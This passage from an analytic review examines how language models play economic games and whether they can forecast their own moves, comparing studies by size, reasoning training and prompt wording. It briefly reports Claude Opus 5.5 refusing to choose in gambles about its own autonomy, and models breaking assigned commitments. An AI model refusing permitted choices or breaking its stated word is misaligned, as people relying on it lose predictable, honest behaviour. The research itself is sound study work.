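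Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the failure to cooperate is no longer limited to reasoning models. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They count Qwen as a non-reasoning model, but they prompted it to write out a chain of thought before choosing, as they did every model except Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off. Only that version of Gemini gave a quick answer. They speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning text that earlier models produced. If so, reasoning training would also affect models that never went through it, and a clean comparison group would be hard to find.

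The instruction to maximize one's own points is a simpler explanation. GPT-4o gave its points in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, where the prompt set no goal, and in about half of those in *CoopEval*, where the prompt included the instruction. Qwen3-30B always gave in Li and Shirado's games with thinking off and nearly always defected in *CoopEval*, which used a different release of the model. The payoffs and wording also differed, so the instruction may not explain the whole change. Even so, if a game's prompt includes such an instruction, a self-prediction prompt that omits it describes a different game.

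In its written reasoning, GPT-4o sometimes identified the action with the higher payoff in every case, but then submitted a random mix of actions to "stay unpredictable". A forecast based on that reasoning would have named the wrong move in some of those games.

In repeated games, switching on a reasoning mode seems to matter much less. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Each prompt stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39% to 40% of rounds both with and without its thinking mode, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5% without thinking and 26.5% with it. Models without a thinking mode also wrote some visible text while deciding, which may explain part of the similarity. The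 partner's earlier moves probably explain more of it, because they give both versions the same strong cue.

### Larger models

Only one of these studies varies size alone. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had reasoning training. He ran each size both as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and after instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests. He also varied the temperature (five settings), numerical precision (two levels) and framing of the prompt (three versions), for a total of 360 combinations. The paper is a working draft by an independent researcher.

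One of his two games was the beauty contest, where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists use it to measure how many steps ahead a player thinks, which the level-k model calls k. A player who assumes that others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone to do that picks 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. People average about 37. At intermediate temperatures, guesses fell steadily with size across the models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which suggests that the larger ones reasoned more steps ahead. The 3 billion model broke this pattern, and the 32 billion model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the highest allowed number instead of the middle. Its guess is easy to predict but doesn't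 fit a simple pattern of larger models reasoning further.

The other game was a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.4 tokens to each player for every token contributed. Model size had no clear effect on the first contribution. Larger models contributed slightly less in the second half of the game, and their contributions depended more on what the other players gave. Teo told each model what the others would give on average and asked for its own contribution. When the others' average rose by 10 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 1.2 to 2.3 tokens more, the 7-billion model 2.5 to 3.4 more, and the 32-billion model 4.7 to 7.0 more. Most people who cooperate conditionally give 5 to 7 more.

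To predict its own moves, the large model therefore has to take the other players into account, while the small model can nearly ignore them. Prompt wording also matters more as models grow. Smaller models contributed more under competitive wording than under cooperative wording, while larger models contributed less. Teo takes this as a sign that only the larger models understood the wording.

Affonso's data covers much larger models, which he compares by where they rank in their developer's lineup. The table gives cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma.

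| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model | Same opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, 39–40% | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 69.0–71.5% | No |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 56.2% | No |

Affonso interprets the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small and large models as a sign that cooperation grows with a model's capacity, but this is hard to establish because the models faced different sets of opponents. Sixteen models, mostly the cheap ones, played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies such as "always defect" or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. Haiku therefore spent most of its games against other small models,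 including GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperates. Because Haiku mostly cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, its opponents may explain some of the gap. The two OpenAI rows in which both models faced the same opponents are better evidence, and in both the larger model cooperates more.

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a short forum post, reports that larger models within a series defect less, which agrees with this and seems to conflict with the results on reasoning. More than 100 models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other, about 10,000 games in total. The post deserves less weight than the other studies. Its text gives no defection rates for individual models, no model sizes and no statistical tests. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so each pair played only about two games. The post says that one model, GLM-4.5, often secured draws through persuasion,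 so the players could apparently talk to each other, which makes it a different game from Affonso's. It also ranks models partly by wins. A model that always defects can never score less than its partner in a match, so a model playing to win has a reason to defect that a model playing for points might not have.

Teo found that larger models settle on somewhat lower contributions, while Affonso and the forum post found more cooperation in larger models. These findings may be compatible if larger models respond more to their partners, cooperating more with cooperators and less with defectors. Affonso's figures give this some support. GPT-5 Nano cooperated after 2.1% of its partner's cooperative moves and 1.0% of its partner's defections. For GPT-5 Mini the rates were 10.5% and 2.8%, and for GPT-4.1, a larger model from an earlier generation, they were 72.2% and 1.5%. Llama 3.3 70B is an exception,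 since it cooperated more often after defections (22.2%) than after cooperative moves (14.3%).

### The developer's other training

Models of similar size from different developers play very differently. The four larger Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated in 69.0% to 71.5% of rounds, while OpenAI's two small GPT-5 models cooperated in 1.5% and 6.3%. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In the ultimatum game, Claude models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, close to the human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

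Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than size, reasoning or generation does. His statistics overstate the support for this conclusion because three of his seven developers, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, contribute only one model each, so knowing the developer is the same as knowing the model. Cooperation ranges from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so the developer alone is a poor predictor for these two companies.

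Cooperation moved in opposite directions across generations of OpenAI's and Google's models. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both companies made reasoning training part of their main line of models during those generations. If reasoning training were the main cause, both series should have moved the same way. Something else in the training must have caused the change in at least one of them, and neither company has published enough to show what it was.

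Teo's study gives the clearest view of one part of that other training, because he had the same Qwen models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned models started with higher contributions and settled at higher levels. Tuning affected the settling level more than twice as much as size did, and size had no detectable effect on the opening level. Teo's explanation is that instruction tuning gives a model a general disposition to contribute. That would fit four of Li and Shirado's five models, which gave 95 to 100 times in 100 prisoner's dilemmas when they answered without reasoning. It doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3, which gave only three times.

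To isolate the effect of reasoning training, a researcher would need to test one model repeatedly during that training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this with a different kind of reinforcement learning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine copies, rewarded every copy for the joint result, and tested the model on collective action during training. Cooperation did not improve uniformly, and it varied with the incentives and with whether the rules were enforced. Since even training that directly rewards teamwork had mixed effects on cooperation, it would be surprising if training on mathematics and programming problems changed every model's play in the same way.

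### What a forecast has to follow

Reasoning could raise or lower the accuracy of models' self-predictions just by changing how often they cooperate, without any change in what they know about themselves. Suppose every model in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma predicts "I would give my points". The five models that answer without reasoning give in 95, 96, 3, 100 and 100 runs, so their predictions would be right about 79% of the time on average. The five with reasoning give in 16, 3, 0, 96 and 0 runs, so their average would be 23%, which is 56 points lower. If all ten predicted "I would keep my points" instead, the averages would be 21% and 77%, and reasoning would appear to improve self-prediction by the same amount.

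Qwen3-30B could avoid the error by writing out the same argument before it predicts, but not if the experimenter lets it reason only while playing the game.

Even without reasoning, a model's general idea of itself may be too coarse to predict its moves in a particular game. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but in at most 18.5% of Affonso's games in any round, including the first. Li and Shirado don't specify whether the players will interact again, while Affonso states that the game has ten rounds. He also labels the options with neutral letters instead of describing a gift, and the payoffs differ. Gemini could correctly predict "I would cooperate" for one prompt and "I would defect" for the other, so a researcher has to put the exact game into the self-prediction prompt, including the number of rounds.

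An average over rounds can hide a pattern, as the average over option orders did in Foster's matching pennies. A model that cooperates in the first seven rounds of every ten-round game and defects in the last three would have a cooperation rate of 70%. If a researcher asks what it would do in an unspecified round, its best answer is "cooperate", which is right 70% of the time. If the researcher names the round, the model can be right every time.

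Gemini 3 Pro comes close to this pattern at the end of the game. It cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than half of the games in every round through the ninth, but never in the tenth. A player can defect in the tenth round without risking retaliation, since no later round follows. Game theorists extend this argument to earlier rounds by backward induction. If both players will defect in round ten whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one. Gemini 3 Pro's play followed this argument only in the last round. A forecast based on its overall cooperation rate of 56% would match its average but would not predict its play in round ten.

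Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of rounds, and its play depended more on its partner's behavior than on the round number. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. A forecaster who always predicted "cooperate" would be right 71.5% of the time, while one who predicted that Opus would copy its partner's last move would be right at least 92.8% of the time from the second round on.

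The same habit may explain how Opus 4.6 plays the last round. It still cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that such models treat cooperation as a value in itself, though he concedes that they may simply not apply backward induction to cooperation. If the rates above also hold in the last round, Opus would cooperate 56.9% of the time when about 59% of its partners had cooperated in the round before. That is plausible, since Opus faced several strategies that defect often. If so, its last-round moves may be no harder to predict than its earlier ones.

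A forecaster could not infer these habits from the payoffs alone. Backward induction predicts defection in the tenth round of every game, which is right for Gemini 3 Pro but wrong for most of Opus's games. It is also wrong for Teo's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept contributing its usual amount in an announced last round at every temperature but one. That model did, however, contribute 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Teo attributes this behavior to the model recalling a response suited to a type of game instead of working through the rounds.

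The structure of a game can affect play more than the choice of model does. In *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, the models earned on average 7% of what they could have gained by moving from universal defection to full cooperation. When the same models played the same games repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, they earned 59%. A model that predicts "I would defect" from its one-shot play would often be wrong in the repeated games.

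A useful self-prediction test for a repeated game would therefore have the model predict its first move, its move after each kind of partner behavior, and its move in an announced final round. Correct predictions from Opus 4.6 would improve on "I usually cooperate", though anyone who has read Affonso's figures could make them too.

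## Whether their moves become more repeatable

Hit rates could rise with size or reasoning training just because play becomes more repeatable. Testing this means separating two properties, since a model can have either one without the other. Repeatability is how often a model makes the same move when researchers sample the same prompt again. Stability across wordings is whether the model keeps the same move when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options.

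### Repeated samples of the same game

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, ran nine models on six one-shot games in groups of three to five players. One is a public goods game in which each player has 5 tokens to keep or contribute. Another, the diner's dilemma, is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. The diners split the bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order, but they all do worse if everyone orders it than if no one does. The other four involve volunteering for a costly task, going to a bar that may be crowded, fishing in a shared lake and choosing how hard to work on a joint project. Players choose between two options in three of the games and pick a number from 0 to 5 in the other three.

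Shi and colleagues sampled each model five times on every scenario at temperature 1. Agreement is the share of the five samples that chose the most common move, averaged over about 750 scenarios.

| Model | Average agreement | Scenarios where all five samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.8% | 60.3% |
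| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.1% | 22.2% |

Repeatability does not consistently rise or fall with size in the GPT-5 family, where the smallest model, nano, is the most repeatable. The two Qwen models better fit the claim that larger models are more repeatable, since the one with 235 billion parameters is far more repeatable than the one with 30 billion. However, only the smaller one is labeled "Instruct", which suggests that their final training also differed.

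The percentages look more impressive than they are. If a model chose between two options by tossing a fair coin, the commonest move in five samples would still have an average share of about 69%, which is Qwen3-30B's score. A better guide to hit rates is the chance that two separate samples match, because that is the hit rate of a model that predicts by sampling from its own policy. Five samples form ten pairs. All ten match when the samples are unanimous, six match when they split four to one, and four match when they split three to two. A split of two, two and one gives two matching pairs. For Qwen3-30B, this gives

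0.222 × 1 + 0.231 × 0.6 + 0.331 × 0.4 + 0.216 × 0.2 = 0.54.

The same calculation gives 0.80 for Qwen3-235B. If the samples outside the most common move were all different from each other, the figures would be slightly lower, at 0.48 for the smaller model and 0.78 for the larger. So if each model drew its predictions from exactly the same distribution as its moves, the larger one would score 26 to 30 points higher. In the GPT-5 family, the same calculation would put nano about 6 points ahead of the full-size model, at 0.85 against 0.79.

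These levels are uncertain because Shi and colleagues also report agreement by game, and the two sets of figures are inconsistent. Both cover about 6,800 decisions, but agreement averages 86% across models and 93% to 94% across games. At least one set must contain an error or use a different calculation. By game, agreement is slightly higher in two-option games than in numerical ones (94.4% against 93.6%), although the diner's dilemma, a two-option game, has the lowest agreement of all. Agreement among five samples can't fall below 60% in a two-option game, whereas all five can differ in a numerical game, so such a small gap suggests that the models choose numbers about as repeatably as they choose between two moves.

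The study's headline result is that models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. But Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves, so that every model faced the same situations. The prompt told the model "You publicly announced" a certain action, reported what the other players had announced, and asked for a private choice. The 56.6% therefore measures how often models broke commitments that someone else had assigned to them. Measuring how well models predict their own moves would require them to write the forecasts.

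A model can play perfectly repeatably and still break many of its announcements. If it ignores them and each possible announcement comes up equally often, it will break half of them in a two-option game and five sixths, or 83%, in a six-option game. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 50% in all three two-option games and 83% in all three numerical games, at every group size. Qwen3-30B never broke an assigned contribution in the public goods game, although it was the least repeatable model overall.

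The models' written reasoning also suggests that they often ignore the announcement. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements for signs that the model realized it was breaking its word. Most models received mostly low ratings, and the lowest rating meant that the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. Payoffs mattered much more. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when doing so would earn them more without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would earn them more at the group's expense.

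### Cooperation rates near 0 and 1

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an average cooperation rate close to 0% or 100% can be enough to show that play is repeatable. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open models with published results from human experiments. In its ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs and a temperature of 0.7, ten of the models cooperated in 73% to 100% of rounds and the other two in 7% or less. None fell between 20% and 50%, the range of averages in human studies.

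For people who cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, always forecasting "defect" would be right 50% to 80% of the time. Five of Bin Tareaf's models always cooperated and Qwen3-4B always defected, so for half of the models a single fixed forecast would be right practically every time. A perfect self-prediction score for these models would therefore mean very little.

The four Qwen3 models, all run with their reasoning mode off, allow a comparison by size within one family. The last row is a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, meaning a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Bin Tareaf counts it as the only reasoning-trained model among the twelve.

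| Model | Cooperation rate | Best hit rate for one fixed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The two smallest models are the most repeatable, though they settle on opposite moves. The R1 distillation is the least repeatable of the twelve, and its cooperation rate varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.30). It completed only 11 runs, against 30 for the others, so this is weak evidence about reasoning training. For models whose play changes at the end of the game, a forecast that specified the round might do better than these figures. Qwen3-32B, for example, defected in 32% of final rounds and never earlier, even in a version of the game where cooperating paid more in every round.

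The same R1 distillation was very repeatable as a responder in the ultimatum game. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for refusing and showed them fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, with 20 games for each offer. The R1 distillation refused offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more, which is close to the best possible play. Qwen3-8B was just as repeatable but accepted everything, even offers of 10 points. A predictor could simply assume that Qwen3-8B always accepts, but would have to compare the offer with 40 to predict the R1 distillation, which any capable outsider could also do.

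### Evidence from choices between gambles

Researchers have measured repeatability more carefully in choices between gambles, where a model has no opponent and picks between two options with different odds and payoffs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models, sampling each choice ten times at temperature 1. If a model picks one option with probability p, its "decisiveness" score is the larger of p and 1 − p, averaged over all the choices. This score is also the highest hit rate a model could achieve when predicting its own choices.

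All the leading commercial models were fairly decisive, and the reasoning models among them (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were generally more decisive than the conversational ones. Because these models differ in many other ways, Ge and colleagues also compared open models of the same family and size that differ in whether their developers trained them for mathematical reasoning. They fitted a choice model whose parameter β measures how consistently a language model picks the option it values more. A β near 0 means the language model chooses almost at random, and the highest value the fit allows is 1,000.

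| Open model | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B, conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B, conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B, reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The reasoning version is much more deterministic in all three pairs. Values near the upper limit can't be compared with each other, so the table can't show whether the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo, which also scored 1,000 on both, is more repeatable than the 7-billion one. The effect is less reliable when the prompt lists past outcomes instead of stating the odds. The mathematical Qwen2.5 then has values of only 7 and 0.82, while the reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B stay in the hundreds, far above their conversational versions.

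Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning distinguishes the two groups, but they don't think reinforcement learning is necessarily responsible. They compared checkpoints of the open models saved after each stage of training and found no systematic effect of the reinforcement learning stage. They suspect the difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. If they are right, a model could become more repeatable by imitating worked reasoning, without the reinforcement learning that usually defines a reasoning model. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, presented in many ways, so its results may not carry over to games.

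For size, the best evidence comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens, and sampled each choice 50 times. They estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two options, and measured how much this estimate varied between repeated runs. They tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation. Within every generation, the estimate varied less for larger models. The variation also shrank from one generation to the next, except in one step between two mini models. They left the models' built-in reasoning modes off, so longer hidden reasoning cannot explain the trend. It is still unclear how much of the trend across generations comes from size.

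The trend did not hold across developers. Among four recent leading models, the variation was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 varied the most, so it was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more repeatable because they increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer each time, whereas a judgment can vary. Other rules can also produce steady choices. The models were steady in scenarios with a strict threshold, such as a bridge that closes if a score falls too low, even though they gave up expected value to stay above it. They were much less steady when the scenario didn't make clear whether to maximize a number or show restraint. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively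 suggest that stability depends on whether a model can settle on a single rule.

If the same is true of games, reasoning should make play most repeatable in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more. It should increase repeatability less for offers in the ultimatum game, where the payoffs alone don't determine the choice. Li and Shirado's results only partly fit this prediction. DeepSeek-R1 always kept its points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on made the opposite move almost as consistently.

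### When the wording changes

A self-prediction prompt changes the wording of the game, because it puts the rules inside a hypothetical question and may present the options differently. A model that always makes the same move under one wording can therefore still mispredict that move.

Bin Tareaf found large effects from small changes. Swapping the order of the two actions, with the same words and payoffs, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points, from 85% to 27%. It lowered Llama 3.1's by 40 points. Suppose a researcher used one order for the game and the other for the prediction, and Qwen3-14B answered each prompt as if it were playing. It would cooperate in 85% of games but predict cooperation only 27% of the time, so its hit rate would be

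0.27 × 0.85 + 0.73 × 0.15 = 0.34.

If both prompts used the same order, the hit rate would be 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.75, even though the model's self-knowledge would be the same.

Such extreme effects were not typical. Changes that only presented the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as giving the model a selfish character or adding moral language, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. One of these content changes, an instruction to reason step by step, lowered cooperation by 99 points in Qwen3-8B, which had cooperated in every round without it. The model's moves were almost perfectly repeatable under each prompt, but a self-prediction that was correct for one prompt would have been wrong for the other almost every time.

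Reasoning models seem to be much less sensitive to wording. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning and conversational models differed more in stability across wordings than in decisiveness. The leading reasoning models made nearly the same choices whichever option came first, while the order strongly affected the conversational models. The reasoning models' choices also changed less when the prompt described an outcome as a loss instead of a gain. This stability probably helps self-prediction more than their extra repeatability does, since the leading conversational models were already fairly decisive.

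Newer models also respond less to changes in the situation. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on 21 situations, ranging from abstract token bets to realistic decisions about medicine, farming or an AI system's own resources. They checked whether each situation shifted the model's choices from those it made with the numbers alone. Claude Sonnet 4's choices shifted in 11 situations, GPT-4o's in 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13 and DeepSeek V3's in 5. Each successor's choices shifted in at most one. The newer Llama and GLM models didn't follow this pattern, and became more sensitive than the older ones to the size and spread of the payoffs.

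The older models could usually calculate the expected value too, but they more often based their choices on the story instead. The newer models' choices are therefore easier to predict, though it may be reasonable for choices to vary with the story, since a pension fund and a token bet can call for different attitudes to risk.

Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. When the decision was about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time if the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% if the sure option came first. A forecast of moves alone would miss this instability, so a self-prediction test would need to count "I would refuse" as a possible answer and keep the order fixed.

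### Messages before the move

Letting players talk before they choose might also make their play steadier. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times in each of six settings, such as a business deal or a team project. In half of the conditions, each player sent one non-binding sentence before every move. Lorè and Heydari calculated the average cooperation rate in each round, fitted a smooth curve to the ten averages, and measured how far the averages were from it.

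At a temperature of 0.8, messages reduced this distance in 20 of 24 combinations of model and setting, with statistically significant reductions in 17. For Qwen 2.5 7B in the neutral setting, the distance fell from 0.37 to 0.06. Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B were already fairly steady, so there was less room for improvement. The results did not follow model size, though a range of 7 to 9 billion parameters is too narrow to say much about scale.

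The measure captures how smoothly cooperation changes from round to round, not how repeatable the moves are. In Lorè and Heydari's runs at temperature 0 without messages, Qwen and Granite 3.3 8B had a distance of 0.52 in most settings, which indicates a very jagged curve, although the 100 games in each setting were essentially identical. Two players who switched together between cooperating and defecting every round would produce a curve like that, and a forecaster who knew the pattern could predict every move. A smooth curve can also come from unpredictable play. If each player cooperated at random half the time, average cooperation would stay near 50% in every round, but nobody could predict any move better than chance.

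At temperature 0, messages made the curves smoother in only 11 of the 24 combinations, all with Qwen or Granite. The curves did not change in another 11, and in a setting about social relationships, messages made Falcon's and Gemma's previously flat curves more jagged. In networks of 50 players, limiting messages to one word sometimes made play less steady than allowing no messages. If players can talk before they choose, a model predicting its own move also has to predict how it will respond to what the other player writes.

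## Experiments that ask for a forecast and then observe the move

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks language models to forecast their own moves in the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and the public goods game, and compares the models by both size and reasoning training. A smaller study of a single game may well exist. The closest published experiments use a different game, ask for a forecast of something other than a move, or have the model speak for an invented person.

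### Forecasting a character's moves in the Trust Game

In the Trust Game, a trustor receives $10 and decides how much of it to send to a trustee. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the trustor sends all $10, the trustee receives $30 and can return $15, which leaves both with more than if the trustor had sent nothing. But a purely selfish trustee returns nothing, so a trustor who expects a selfish trustee sends nothing.

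Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared models' forecasts in this game with their play. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion, none of which has reasoning training. The models always played the trustor and always in character. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, education and political views, with random scores for five personality traits, and told the model to base its decision on that profile.

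The models were therefore predicting how they would act when playing an invented person. Such predictions matter to researchers who want to replace human subjects with simulated ones, but they are weaker evidence about self-prediction. A model could predict its own moves accurately and still fail here if its description of how a conscientious person would act doesn't match how it acts when playing one.

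In the first comparison, the model ranked groups of people, such as age groups, by how trusting they were or how much they would send. It then played one round as each of 50 characters, and Mannekote and colleagues ranked the same groups by their average transfer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives the median score over nine characteristics for each way of asking.

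| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups are more trusting? (no mention of the game) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Which groups are more trusting? (rules included) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars will each group send? (rules included) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The larger Llama model scored higher than the smaller one when the question included the rules, and lower when it didn't. The larger model scored about 0.5 however the researchers asked, while the smaller model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.80.

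These differences rest on very little data. Citizenship has only two groups, so its score can only be 1 or −1. With three groups, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Some groups also contain only a few of the fifty characters, so their average transfers depend partly on which other traits those characters happened to have.

Mannekote and colleagues also compared the share of variation in transfers that each characteristic should explain, as implied by the forecast, with the share it explained in play. The median error was 0.01 to 0.03 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.09 to 0.21 for the 8-billion one, depending on the question. This is the study's clearest advantage for a larger model, but it comes from a single pair of models. When asked for dollar amounts, all three models forecast a far larger effect of personality than they showed in play. Their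 errors for openness were between 0.54 and 0.56, or more than half of all the variation.

The second comparison comes closer to a real self-prediction test, because it follows individual characters through up to six rounds. The trustee was a fixed rule that returned $1, $3 or $5 every round, or everything it had if that was less. The model received a description of the trustee and the state of the game, and forecast how many dollars it would send the trustee. It then played, writing out some reasoning before each move, and the researchers averaged the absolute difference in dollars between forecast and transfer.

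Forecast errors grew the further ahead the model had to predict, for nearly every combination of model and partner. The exception was the smaller Llama with the partners that returned $3 and $5, where the error stayed flat or fell slightly. Being larger therefore didn't keep a model's forecasts from getting worse, though this result covers only how fast the errors grew, not how large they were.

Chance cannot explain much of this error. The partner followed a fixed rule, and the models ran at a temperature of 0.05, where they nearly always repeat the same answer. The most profitable move was also easy to find. If the partner can return only what it has just received, sending $1 to the $3 partner earns $2 and sending $2 to the $5 partner earns $3, more than any other whole-dollar transfer to the same partner. A model that worked this out both when forecasting and when playing would have made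 no errors with those partners. Some of the error may come from the prompts, because the forecasting prompt summarized the state of the game while the playing prompt contained the game's history.

### Giving the model its own forecast

Mannekote and colleagues then put the model's own ranking into the prompt before it played. They also tried slightly altered rankings (correlation 0.8 with the original) and heavily altered ones (0.2). The table shows how well the model's play matched the ranking in the prompt. The first row, where the prompt contained no ranking, shows how well its play matched its own forecast.

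| Ranking in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Slightly altered | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Heavily altered | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Both Llama models became more consistent when they saw their own forecasts, and the smaller one gained more. This doesn't mean they got better at predicting their own moves, because a model that can see its forecast can follow it. A self-prediction test therefore asks for the forecast and the move in separate conversations.

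The rest of the table doesn't fit the idea that the models simply follow whatever ranking they see, however. When shown the slightly altered ranking, the smaller Llama played in a way that had almost no relation to it. Its play matched the heavily altered ranking better, which no simple account predicts and which probably reflects noise from the small sample. Gemma's play lost all relation to its own forecast once the forecast was in the prompt.

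Mannekote and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but they suggest that such models might be more consistent because they can carry a stated belief through several steps to an action.

### Forecasting a conclusion before reasoning

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models about themselves, without assigning them a character to play. In one task, a model had to forecast quickly what conclusion it would reach after long reasoning.

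The task uses ethical dilemmas with two options, A and B. A model answered each dilemma in three ways:

- For its reasoned answer, it thought the dilemma through in writing and then stated the probability that it would take each action. The researchers repeated this ten times and averaged the probabilities.
- For its forecast, the prompt announced that the model would soon solve the dilemma step by step, told it not to solve it now, and asked what probabilities its future self would give.
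- For its quick answer, it stated its probabilities immediately, with no mention of a future self.

A forecast is informative only if it comes closer to the reasoned answer than the quick answer does. Otherwise the model may have ignored the question about its future self and just answered the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = p_A ln(p_A / q_A) + p_B ln(p_B / q_B),

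where p is the reasoned answer and q is either the forecast or the quick answer. It is 0 when the two are identical. Suppose a model's reasoned answer gives option A 80%, its forecast says 70% and its quick answer says 50%. The divergence is about 0.03 for the forecast and 0.19 for the quick answer, so the model anticipated most of the effect of its own reasoning.

The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. This filter makes a generic forecast less useful, because assistants would not all give the same answer. The table shows each model's score for forecasting its reasoned answers and its score on a second task, naming a particular word of an answer before writing it.

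| Model | Forecasts its reasoned answer | Forecasts a word of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 68.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.1% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 62.7% | 50.6% |
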